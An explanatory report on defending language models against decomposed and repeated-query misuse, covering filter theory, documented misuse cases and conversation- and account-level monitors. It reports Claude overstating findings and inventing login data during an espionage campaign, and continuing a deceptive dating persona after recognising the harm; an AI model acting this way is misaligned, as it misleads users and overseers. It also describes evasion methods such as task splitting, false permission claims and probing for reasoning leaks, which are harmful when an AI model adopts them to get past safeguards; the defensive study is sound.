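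A provider could fix this by assuming better-informed attackers. If the assumed set includes a contestant who saw the coin, the answer about the match leaks 0.69 nats by itself, and under a limit of 0.05 the system could give that answer only about 7% of the time. If the set includes every state of knowledge an attacker could reach through earlier answers, the single-answer limit covers each new answer. The total leak then stays within kε without a second term, at least for attackers who reason correctly from what they learn.

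For almost any useful fact, an attacker could be missing only that fact. A provider that plans for such attackers must treat nearly every answer as a large leak and withhold most answers. The main difficulty for any filter on single answers is that it misses combinations if it is designed for attackers who know little, but blocks a great deal of harmless material if it is designed for attackers who know a lot.

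Privacy researchers have found the same problem. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) studies guarantees that hold only against attackers with particular prior beliefs. In one example, each release contains two complete databases, one real and one a decoy. One shows that a secret is true and the other shows that it is false, so a reader who cannot tell which is real learns nothing about the secret. A second release contains the same real database with a new decoy, so the database that appears in both releases must be the real one. Bai and colleagues call such examples pathological, but they prove that even when one release leaks nothing, there is no guarantee about what two releases leak together. They also prove that these guarantees add up safely only under conditions similar to those of differential privacy, a stricter standard.

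An attacker's knowledge also changes during the exchange. *Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy* (2026) covers attackers who know only how the data are distributed, and each answer they receive reduces their uncertainty. A limit based on what they knew before the first query may therefore be wrong by the tenth. In some settings, though, their remaining uncertainty lets a database answer more queries than differential privacy would allow.

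The guarantee also holds only for a fixed number of queries, and a filter without memory can't stop someone from sending 40 queries to a system designed for 20. Enforcing a maximum requires a record of who asked what, which stateful defenses keep. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) gives a related limit for attackers, who need a minimum number of queries inversely proportional to the information each one leaks. The composition theorem also assumes a fixed set of queries, but a real attacker can read the first answers before choosing the next question.

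Finally, the provider has to know L, the most that one answer could leak to any assumed attacker. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate this for free text, which can reveal things it does not state. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave language models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a story. A second model then saw two stories written with different secrets and tried to match a word to the right one, a task where random guessing would succeed 50% of the time. The stories leaked information about the secret words, and the leakage grew sharply with model size in two model families. Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models told the same few stock jokes whatever the word was. A filter that searched for the secret word would have missed the leakage in the stories.

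### What databases teach about language models

In the salary example, refusing questions about very small groups failed to protect one employee. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that this weakness is general and hard to remove.

A tracker is a question about a medium-sized group, such as all the men in a company. Combining that group with a very small one makes a group large enough for the database to answer questions about, and the questioner can then subtract the extra people. Earlier trackers worked against one person whom the questioner already knew something about. Denning and colleagues found a general kind that works for the whole database and requires no prior knowledge of anyone in it. With it, a questioner can calculate any refused statistic from at most six permitted ones.

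Denning and colleagues proved that almost all databases have a general tracker and that finding one is usually easy. To rule out general trackers by group size alone, a database of n people would have to refuse every question about fewer than n/4 or more than 3n/4 of them. Even then, other methods of exposing records might work. They concluded that severe size limits would make a database useless for statistics without making its records secure.

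Differential privacy adds random noise to the answers instead of choosing which questions to refuse. In its basic form, it requires that replacing one person's record change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. If k releases each satisfy this definition at ε, together they satisfy it at kε. This bound needs no dependence term because the definition already covers an attacker who knows everyone else's record.

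*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) translates these budgets into an attacker's beliefs. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain person is in a database, and each release has ε = 0.05. Adding up the ε values guarantees that the attacker's belief will stay below 80% for only 27 releases. Sharper theorems, which accept a small chance of failure, extend this to 50 or 95 releases. These figures differ because some proofs are tighter than others, while the actual leakage is the same in all three cases. They are worst-case limits, so a particular system may leak much less.

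Language model providers can adopt the idea of a budget for a whole series of answers, and can learn from the warning that rules about single questions are easy to get around. Noise is much harder to adapt. Differential privacy hides one person's contribution and leaves general facts visible. Kazan and colleagues give the example of a study showing that smoking causes lung cancer, which changes what people believe about a smoker's health whether or not that smoker took part. Differential privacy permits this kind of learning, but for a language model, the dangerous knowledge is usually a general fact. Noise can obscure one salary and leave the average usable, but no comparable method obscures a general fact for attackers while keeping it clear for everyone else.

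A database also has a known list of records to protect, while a model provider cannot list every dangerous conclusion in advance. Attackers may get some of the pieces from other sources, and the provider's budget would not count those pieces.

### Proofs that no filter is perfect

Several recent theorems address the more basic problem of whether a filter can judge even one request or answer correctly. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves two such results under cryptographic assumptions. First, some language models have harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. Second, for any language model, there is a modified version and a standard of harm for which no efficient filter can distinguish the modified model's harmful outputs from the original's, even if the filter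 runs for longer than the model. The paper concludes that developers cannot achieve safety with filters that have no access to the model's internals.

The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is broader than these theorems justify. The theorems prove that some models defeat every such filter, but a provider's own model may not be one of them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them. They cite a theft of more than $60 million from a digital-currency system in 2016. This is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that filters on current models must fail.

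Other proofs use the theory of computation. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved that if a model can produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm correctly classifies every output. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever take a harmful action is not, so any filter for it makes infinitely many mistakes. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a similar proof for guardrails that decide which programs an AI agent may run.

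Amer and colleagues note that if a model's outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists in principle, although nobody may know how to build it. Their theorem also sets no minimum for the average error rate, because even infinitely many mistakes can have a tiny combined probability. Their analysis excludes attacks that combine permitted outputs. A perfect filter for single answers would still pass both answers about the coin and the door.

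A low average error rate gives limited reassurance about selection loops, because an attacker does not send typical requests. Amer and colleagues show that the expected harm per use is at least α × σ × λ, where α is the share of uses that come from attackers, σ is the probability that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ is the minimum harm each such output does. This bound holds however rarely the filter errs on ordinary requests. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, a billion uses will produce about 50,000 forbidden outputs.

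## What do documented cases show?

Expected harm depends on the share of uses that come from attackers and how often those attackers succeed. Laboratory tests can't measure either number. Neither can be calculated from published cases, because nobody can count misuse that went unnoticed. Misuse is especially hard to notice when every part of the task looks harmless, so published cases probably understate how often attackers use decomposition.

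The evidence comes mainly from model providers and from investigators who recover files from attackers' computers. Providers can read the requests sent to their own models, but they usually can't track what happens to the answers. Investigators can see what happened next, but only for attackers who left files behind.

### An espionage campaign that used Claude

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into the computer systems of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

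The attackers had built an outer loop of software around Claude. It recorded the state of each attack, moved the attack from one phase to the next, combined results from many sessions and adapted later requests to earlier findings. Claude also divided the work into technical tasks for other instances of Claude, and each task looked legitimate on its own. The campaign therefore used both decomposition and iterative refinement. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, perhaps four to six times per campaign according to Anthropic's shorter summary.

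Anthropic could observe the requests, their timing and Claude's answers. It inferred its best-known figure, that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from the speed, volume and pattern of this activity, but did not publish the calculation. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is strong evidence of automation. The summary originally said thousands per second, and Anthropic corrected it the next day. But request counts are a poor measure of who did the important work, since a person's choice of target may produce only one request. Anthropic also attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but did not give its evidence.

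Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It did not explain how it linked separate sessions, but said that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. The pattern of activity over time seems to have exposed the campaign, after many individual requests had passed the safeguards.

It is unclear how much decomposition helped, because the operators also lied to Claude about who they were and why they wanted the work done. Anthropic called this pretence the key to getting Claude to take part. No controlled comparison like Isak and Dressman's exists for the real campaign.

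Outside security researchers criticised Anthropic for not publishing indicators of compromise (traces of an attack, such as network addresses and file signatures, that defenders can look for on their own systems). Some also doubted that the attack had been as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. Anthropic itself reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, including login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. They also relied mostly on standard open-source tools, which suggests that Claude helped them more by saving time and labour than by providing new techniques.

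### Logs from attackers' own machines

Programs that connect a computer to an AI model often log what the user types. In August 2026, Talos, Cisco's security research group, published a study of such logs from the machines of people doing malicious or suspicious work. The study described around ten operations in detail. One left 64 recorded sessions, while another left no conversations, only the operator's standing instructions for the model and the resulting tools and data. Talos called the whole collection significant but did not give its size.

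The operators usually claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Splitting a task across sessions and files also worked, but Talos did not count how often it saw either method, so the comparison is only its analysts' impression. The collection depends on what operators left behind, so it may overrepresent careless ones, and more careful operators may split their tasks more often. Brown and colleagues' GPT-5 results suggest that splitting tasks would become more attractive if providers made false claims less effective.

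The clearest case of decomposition in the study is Hephaestus, a toolkit for breaking into computer systems without human help. Its operators divided each campaign among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective. Talos found almost no sign of refusals, and the recovered files indicated a series of successful intrusions, mainly in Southeast Asia. Talos concluded that dividing the work had kept the safeguards from triggering. This is plausible, but security testers use similar tools lawfully, so the models might have done some of the work even if it had not been divided.

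The operator's skill made a large difference. One novice wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and the model built a basic version before the purpose became clear. It then resisted further requests. The novice could not improve the tool alone and spent much of the conversation arguing with the model. The basic version got through because the early messages were judged separately, even though all the messages were in one conversation.

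Another operator knew the bulk email business well but was not a programmer. The model built a large mailing system, but its messages failed an authentication check throughout the recorded period, and the model spent a substantial share of the sessions repairing problems it had caused. In a third case, the model tried about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. Skilled operators achieved much more, and Talos concluded that an operator's skill largely determined how much impact they could have with AI.

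The logs do not measure uplift, because they do not show what the same people could have done without AI. In at least one case, the guarded model added little. After it repeatedly refused, the operator switched to a model without safeguards and completed the work there.

### Feedback from the outside world

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones, so they do not represent typical misuse. The report includes indicators of compromise for several cases, which the 2025 account did not.

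A group based in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed its full intent. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket and returned within hours to work out why the test had failed. The case combines decomposition with slow refinement, with feedback from a physical test. Anthropic inferred that the flight had failed from the software work and the group's later questions. It had no evidence that the group had fielded a working weapon, and it acknowledged that it could see little of the wider programme.

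Two other groups automated their refinement loops. One, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, had agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. The detection results served as the score, so the group was using Claude to search for a way past other companies' safeguards. Anthropic warned that such attackers could, in theory, adapt faster than defenders, but it gave no figures for how quickly or how often the rebuilding worked.

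The second group was made up of Chinese-speaking operators whose agents revised attack code until it worked against laboratory copies of products. One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month. Testing code this way is a much better way to select attacks than relying on a model's opinion of its own work, because the code either works on the copy or fails.

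Anthropic also found a real case resembling the model pairs in Jones and colleagues' experiments. A platform serving dozens of life-science researchers used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic considered some of the research dangerous but did not claim that the researchers intended harm. It also did not show that using both models produced anything the permissive one could not have produced alone.

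### Ordinary writing that serves a deception

In some frauds, every piece of text is ordinary, and the deception is about who is using it. In threat reports from February and June 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write résumés, cover letters and interview answers for job applicants who appeared to be using false identities. The activity resembled schemes that other companies had linked to North Korea, but OpenAI could not determine where the users were.

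Nothing in the case shows that the users divided the work to get past a filter. The case resembles decomposition because individually harmless documents (a résumé, a cover letter and a set of interview answers) can together support a false identity, but any job application has these parts. Even a filter that checked all the documents together might not have been able to detect that the applicant's identity was false.

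Anthropic's 2026 report describes a larger case of this kind. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played thousands of people, while the studio advertised the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personalities in conversation with at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange showed the deception or the payment scheme. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but continued in character. A safeguard that acted on that reasoning might have stopped those replies but would have missed most of the operation.

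### When the answers themselves are the prize

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A competitor can do the same to a model it does not own by collecting a very large number of its answers. Unlike in the decomposition attacks described earlier, the answers do not have to fit together into one forbidden result. Each answer is another example of how the stronger model works, and the value of the collection depends on the number and quality of the answers.

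In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy honest user could easily reach. Anthropic gave the example of a request for careful data analysis, which looks harmless by itself but becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

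By September, the count was much higher and Anthropic had named seven developers.

| Developer | February disclosure | September disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July 2026 |
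| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total given |
| SenseTime | not named | no total given |

The rows cover different periods, so they do not rank the developers by speed. The totals also mix several uses. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them.

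One developer also ran something close to repeated sampling, though its test used a different technique in each request, unlike the bakery script. It sent more than 12,000 requests to find out which techniques would make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the developer used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A low success rate was enough because a technique that works can be reused.

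Anthropic observed the exchanges and the accounts, and inferred who was behind them. It based its February attributions on matching internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The effect on the developers' models is less certain. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation could bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, which makes a large benefit plausible but does not show how much any of the seven gained.

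On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations against six Chinese companies. Five were also on Anthropic's list, and the sixth was StepFun. The agencies said the companies had been distilling models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that this phrase is an inference and that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction.

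The advisory supports Anthropic's account but may not be fully independent of it. Both describe MiniMax redirecting its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, a detail Anthropic had already published in February. The agencies also called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, but a count of exchanges cannot establish that because it does not show how much the companies' own research contributed.

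The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as baseless in fact and law, and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). It also accused the United States of double standards, saying that American companies had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. The ministry did not address the reported networks of fraudulent accounts. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

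The US and Chinese governments agree that distillation can be legitimate. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the US agencies acknowledge its ordinary uses but object to the scale and manner of the alleged Chinese campaigns. A filter that checks a single answer cannot detect the scale or manner of a campaign.

Even a record of every request may not reveal that someone is collecting a model's outputs. Anthropic reports that SenseTime's training data included conversations with Claude that it had bought from outside vendors. Other people had held those conversations for their own purposes, through services that logged and sold them. The requests could have been ordinary, because the collection happened after Claude had answered.

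## How do defenses that read a whole conversation work?

A defense can catch some decomposition attacks by judging each new message together with the earlier conversation. Suppose someone asks the newspaper's crossword chatbot today's clues one at a time in a single chat. A filter that checks only the latest message receives a general-knowledge question. A monitor that reads the whole chat can detect that the first twelve questions follow the order of today's clues, and block the thirteenth.

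A chatbot already uses the earlier messages in a conversation to write its replies, but it often fails to detect a harmful purpose that builds up gradually. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) compares how models respond to the same harmful goals in a single request and over a simulated conversation. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, produced harmful answers for 10% of the goals in single requests and 86% in conversations. For GPT-5-mini, the figure rose from zero to 14%. A separate monitor can be used solely to check the conversation for a harmful purpose.

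### Rechecking the whole task after each part

Yueh-Han and colleagues built a simple monitor of this kind in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. Their dataset, DecomposedHarm, contains 4,634 tasks in question answering, image generation and general work by AI agents. Each task has a version divided into harmless-looking parts. Without a monitor, these versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

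The monitor is a small language model with carefully written instructions. It evaluates the first part alone, then the first two together, then the first three, so it can stop a task as soon as the purpose becomes clear. It had a defense success rate of 93%, outperforming Meta's safety classifier Llama-Guard-4 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. It also cut costs by 90% and delay by 50%.

Yueh-Han and colleagues call this kind of defense "surprisingly easy". One likely reason is that all the parts arrive in one conversation, and recognising a harmful plan is easier than carrying it out. The 93% figure is useful only if the false positive rate is also low.

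A filter that rereads the whole conversation whenever a new message arrives will read 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 messages over a 20-message conversation, compared with 20 for a filter that judges each message separately. Providers can avoid much of this repeated work by storing the calculations from earlier turns.

### Reading answers in context

Some answers cannot be judged without the question. "Left" is informative only to someone who knows the question was "Which door hides the prize?" Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that withstood thousands of hours of testing, checked requests and answers separately. Testers later found attacks that exploited this separation.

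In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier. This language model checks the request, then repeatedly checks the answer in the context of the conversation while the guarded model is still writing it. They trained the classifier on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the guarded model may and may not say. The rules in these tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

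The exchange classifier was more robust than the old pair but used 50% more compute. The team reduced this with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. In one version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the strong one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade used on average about 1/3 + 1/10, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the strong classifier on everything. A false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the provider can set the first threshold low.

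The final version replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Because the model already computes these numbers, the probe needs very little extra computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the strong classifier, and the system then combines their scores. The two tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than combining two classifiers. Google also uses activation probes against cyber misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that a cascade of a probe and a language model missed less misuse than the language model alone, while calling the language model less than 10% of the time.

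Human testers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions from each version of Anthropic's system. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is a single method that worked on more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Cost compared with the old pair | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
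| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then strong classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then strong classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions against the final system. But one vulnerability is too few for a precise comparison with the old pair. If the final system were as vulnerable as the old pair, chance would produce a split at least this favourable about 15% of the time. The evidence for the whole approach is stronger, because the three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. The attempts are not strictly comparable, though, because the questions and payments changed between some rounds.

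Expert testers outside the paid programme found methods that worked on all the questions against the version with two classifiers. They needed considerable effort and automated tools, which suggests that an attacker who runs requests in a loop could be a more serious threat than one who types them by hand.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. It reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, when the system ran in shadow mode, recording its decisions without blocking anyone. The new design probably explains only part of the fall, because Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of 0.073% for their own version of the old design.

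### Steering, forecasting and reading activations

Constitutional Classifiers++ decides whether to let an exchange continue, but other monitors do different things. Guo and colleagues' monitor, TrajSafe, advises the model on how to reply. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes RECAST, which predicts whether and when a conversation will become harmful. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) presents the Iris Cyber Probe, which marks the passages where misuse occurs.

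| | TrajSafe | RECAST | Iris Cyber Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Text of the conversation and the monitor's own earlier advice | Text of the requests and answers | The guarded model's activations |
| Decision | Stay silent or advise the model | Warn if harm is likely within three turns | Flag the current passage |
| Training data | Simulated conversations with harmful and harmless goals | 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless conversations | Over a million labelled passages from about 52,000 conversations |
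| Errors on harmless conversations | Intervenes on about 5% of turns | Raises false alarms in 12.3% of conversations | Flags 0.56% of coding sessions and 5.4% of conversations in a harder test |

The error rates do not rank the three designs, because they count different things on different conversations.

TrajSafe is a small language model that chooses among twelve actions before each reply. It can do nothing, have the model ask what the user wants the information for, limit the detail, steer towards a safer goal, or tell the model to refuse. Its advice goes into the instructions that the guarded model receives. Guo and colleagues first trained it on examples, then used reinforcement learning, which makes choices that earn a higher reward more likely. The reward for a conversation is

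R = ½(1 − h) + ½s

where h is a harmfulness score between 0 and 1 and s rewards restraint. In a harmless conversation, s is 1 if TrajSafe stays silent and less than 0.3 if it ever intervenes. In a harmful one, s is 0 for no interventions and 1 for one or two, and it falls by 0.3 for each further intervention. Warning on every turn therefore earns a poor reward, and so does never warning.

In tests with simulated users, TrajSafe cut the share of harmful conversations from 86% to 10% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 14% to 0.8% for GPT-5-mini. With the strongest competing safeguard, 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's conversations were still harmful, and the model refused requests in 55% of harmless conversations. It refused requests in 12% of harmless conversations with TrajSafe and 9% with no monitor. TrajSafe added 34% to the time per turn.

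TrajSafe intervened on 5% of turns in harmless conversations and on 27% to 40% of turns in harmful ones. The harmless conversations followed plans of about four steps, so TrajSafe could have intervened in as many as one in five of them. Many interventions are milder than a refusal, but they can still spoil an answer. When Guo and colleagues gave the models general-knowledge exam questions, TrajSafe intervened on about 13% of them. For example, it treated some medical exam questions as real patients' requests and advised the model to recommend a specialist.

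RECAST converts each request and answer into a list of numbers, compares the latest turn with recent and older ones, and estimates the probability that the first harmful answer will come in one, two or three turns, or later. If these probabilities are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the risk within three turns is 60%. RECAST warns when this risk exceeds a threshold. Its training set includes difficult harmless conversations, which Lin and colleagues made by rewriting harmful turns as discussions of safety.

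RECAST forecast 88.3% of failures, an average of 2.41 turns in advance. Lowering its threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. At a threshold of 0.3, it forecast 91.8% of failures, an average of 3.3 turns in advance, but false alarms rose to 18.6%. At 0.7, false alarms fell to 9.8%, but it forecast only 85.7% of failures, an average of 2.1 turns in advance. False alarms also varied by subject, from 2.4% for misinformation and hate to 24.6% for privacy.

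A forecast prevents harm only if the response to it works. In live tests against four attack methods, RECAST reduced the average attack success rate from 71.5% to 45.9%. If it had forecast 88.3% of the successful attacks and every warning had stopped the attack, the rate would have fallen to about 8%. The gap may mean that RECAST is worse at forecasting live attacks than recorded ones, or that the response to a warning often fails. A defense that used the conversation history without forecasting did equally well, at 45.7%, so these tests do not show that advance warning is better than good detection.

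The Iris Cyber Probe is a small network that reads the activations of Beam, a large language model from Reflection AI. It updates its score after each token (a word or part of a word), using a running memory of the conversation. Most earlier probes learned from one label per turn or conversation. Alfano and colleagues instead had a language model divide each conversation into passages and label each passage, so the probe could learn to flag a harmful request and then stop flagging if the model refused.

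The probe and a text-reading monitor based on another large model, Kimi K3, were set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. In new conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for the text monitor. The probe also flagged a larger share of harmless passages (10.8% versus 7.2%), so part of its higher detection rate comes from flagging more passages overall. In 28% of harmful conversations, the probe's first alert came after the first harmful passage.

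Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The probe would have cut the share of attempts that succeeded without an alert from 8.27% to 0.56%, a 93% reduction. However, the number of harmful behaviors with at least one unflagged success fell by only 79%, from 77 to 16 of the 88 tested. This second measure matters more against an attacker who can retry. Because the attacks were recorded without the probe, the test could not show how well an attacker would do by adapting to it.

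### Why long harmless conversations raise more alarms

The formula for repeated sampling also applies to false alarms, because each harmless message is another chance for one. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, about 1% of harmless ten-message conversations will contain a false alarm, as will nearly 10% of 100-message ones. To keep the chance at 1% over 100 messages, the provider would have to reduce the error rate per message to about 0.01%. Raising the threshold for flagging enough to do that would usually make the monitor miss more real misuse.

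Real errors are not independent. A monitor might repeatedly flag a computer-security student by mistake but never flag a novelist. The monitor would then flag fewer conversations than the formula predicts, but the same people would suffer most of the errors.

As expected, RECAST's false alarm rate was higher in longer conversations, at 19.3% in those of eight or more turns compared with 5.3% in those of up to three. Longer conversations also contain more evidence, and the share of failures it forecast rose from 79.4% to 93.2%. Agent sessions can be much longer. Some harmless coding sessions in the Iris test ran to about a million tokens, so Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds by the share of whole conversations flagged instead of the share of messages.

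Monitors that add up evidence can also raise false alarms, because small harmless changes accumulate. If each harmless message adds an average of 0.1 to a running score and the alarm sounds at 3, an ordinary conversation will trigger it after about 30 messages. Raising the threshold would avoid this but could let through an attack made up of a few small steps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, found this effect in a monitor they built to add up changes in a model's activations. They corrected it by removing the average harmless change and the most common kinds of harmless variation from the score. In a test where only about a quarter of the steps in each attack were harmful, the correction raised detection from 7–40% to 60–85%, depending on the model.

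A test made up of short, tidy conversations will make a monitor look better than it is. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) instead uses 2,000 real conversations that match the attacks in length. A monitor's false alarm rate also depends on the data used to set its alarm threshold. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), one detector raised false alarms on 11.6% of about 1,000 ordinary conversations when its threshold was set on one version of a test set, and on 20% when it was set on another version.

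### When the parts are in separate conversations

All these monitors track only one conversation at a time. The Iris probe's memory starts at zero in each new conversation, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only single sessions. If the crossword reader opens a new chat for every clue, each chat contains one question, so f(m_1, …, m_t) becomes f(m_1), the same as a filter on a single message. Repeated sampling creates the same problem when each draw is a new conversation.

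In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that read one context at a time. At modest false positive rates, it caught essentially every attack contained in a single context, but only about 20% of those spread across separate accounts. Detecting the rest requires evidence from several conversations at once.

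## How do defenses that connect sessions and accounts work?

To judge several conversations together, a provider has to keep some record of the earlier ones. Researchers have tried several kinds, from a short list of each user's most suspicious requests to clusters of similar requests from all users.

### Similar queries in image classification

The idea comes from research on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it very slightly. If the attacker sees only the labels, they have to find the right changes by repeatedly altering the picture, sending it and reading the label. Each picture looks harmless, but the attacker sends thousands of nearly identical ones, which ordinary users seldom do.

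*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) presents a detector for such series. It converts each picture into a short list of numbers, so that pictures that look alike get similar lists, and stores each user's lists separately. When a new picture arrives, the detector calculates its average distance from the 50 most similar pictures from the same user. If the average falls below a threshold, the provider can close the account. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

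They then ran two standard attacks against it. Both eventually succeeded every time, but one triggered an average of 288 detections over about 14,700 pictures, and the other 6,377 over about 325,000. Both rates equal one detection per 51 pictures, the maximum for this detector, because it needs 50 earlier pictures and clears its record after each detection. If the attacker loses an account with every detection, a single success would take hundreds or thousands of accounts.

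Later work found limits to such detectors. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that lowering the false positive rate also lowers the highest detection rate a detector can guarantee. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that harmless users can also send series of similar pictures, such as stills from a security camera. The bakery script's 100 identical requests would look just as suspicious.

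Similarity is an even less reliable sign of decomposition, because the parts of a divided task may have little in common. Defenses for language models therefore also have to analyze what the requests and answers mean.

### A record of each user's most suspicious requests

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown and colleagues gave each user a buffer, a record short enough for a judge model to read in one go. A small safety classifier scores how harmful each request is, and the buffer keeps the 30 highest-scoring ones. When the user sends a new request, the judge reads the buffer, starting with the most suspicious entry, and decides whether the user is harmful. If it decides they are, the provider refuses their later requests.

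The buffer can keep a suspicious request from March alongside a related one from June, even if the user sent hundreds of unrelated messages in between. A record of only the latest messages would soon lose the March request as ordinary messages replaced it.

The team measured detection quality by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users with a buffer of 30 requests. With Llama-Guard-3-8B, a smaller model the team had trained on examples of divided tasks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The large model was much better at finding a pattern across 30 requests, even though the small model's training had made it better at judging single ones.

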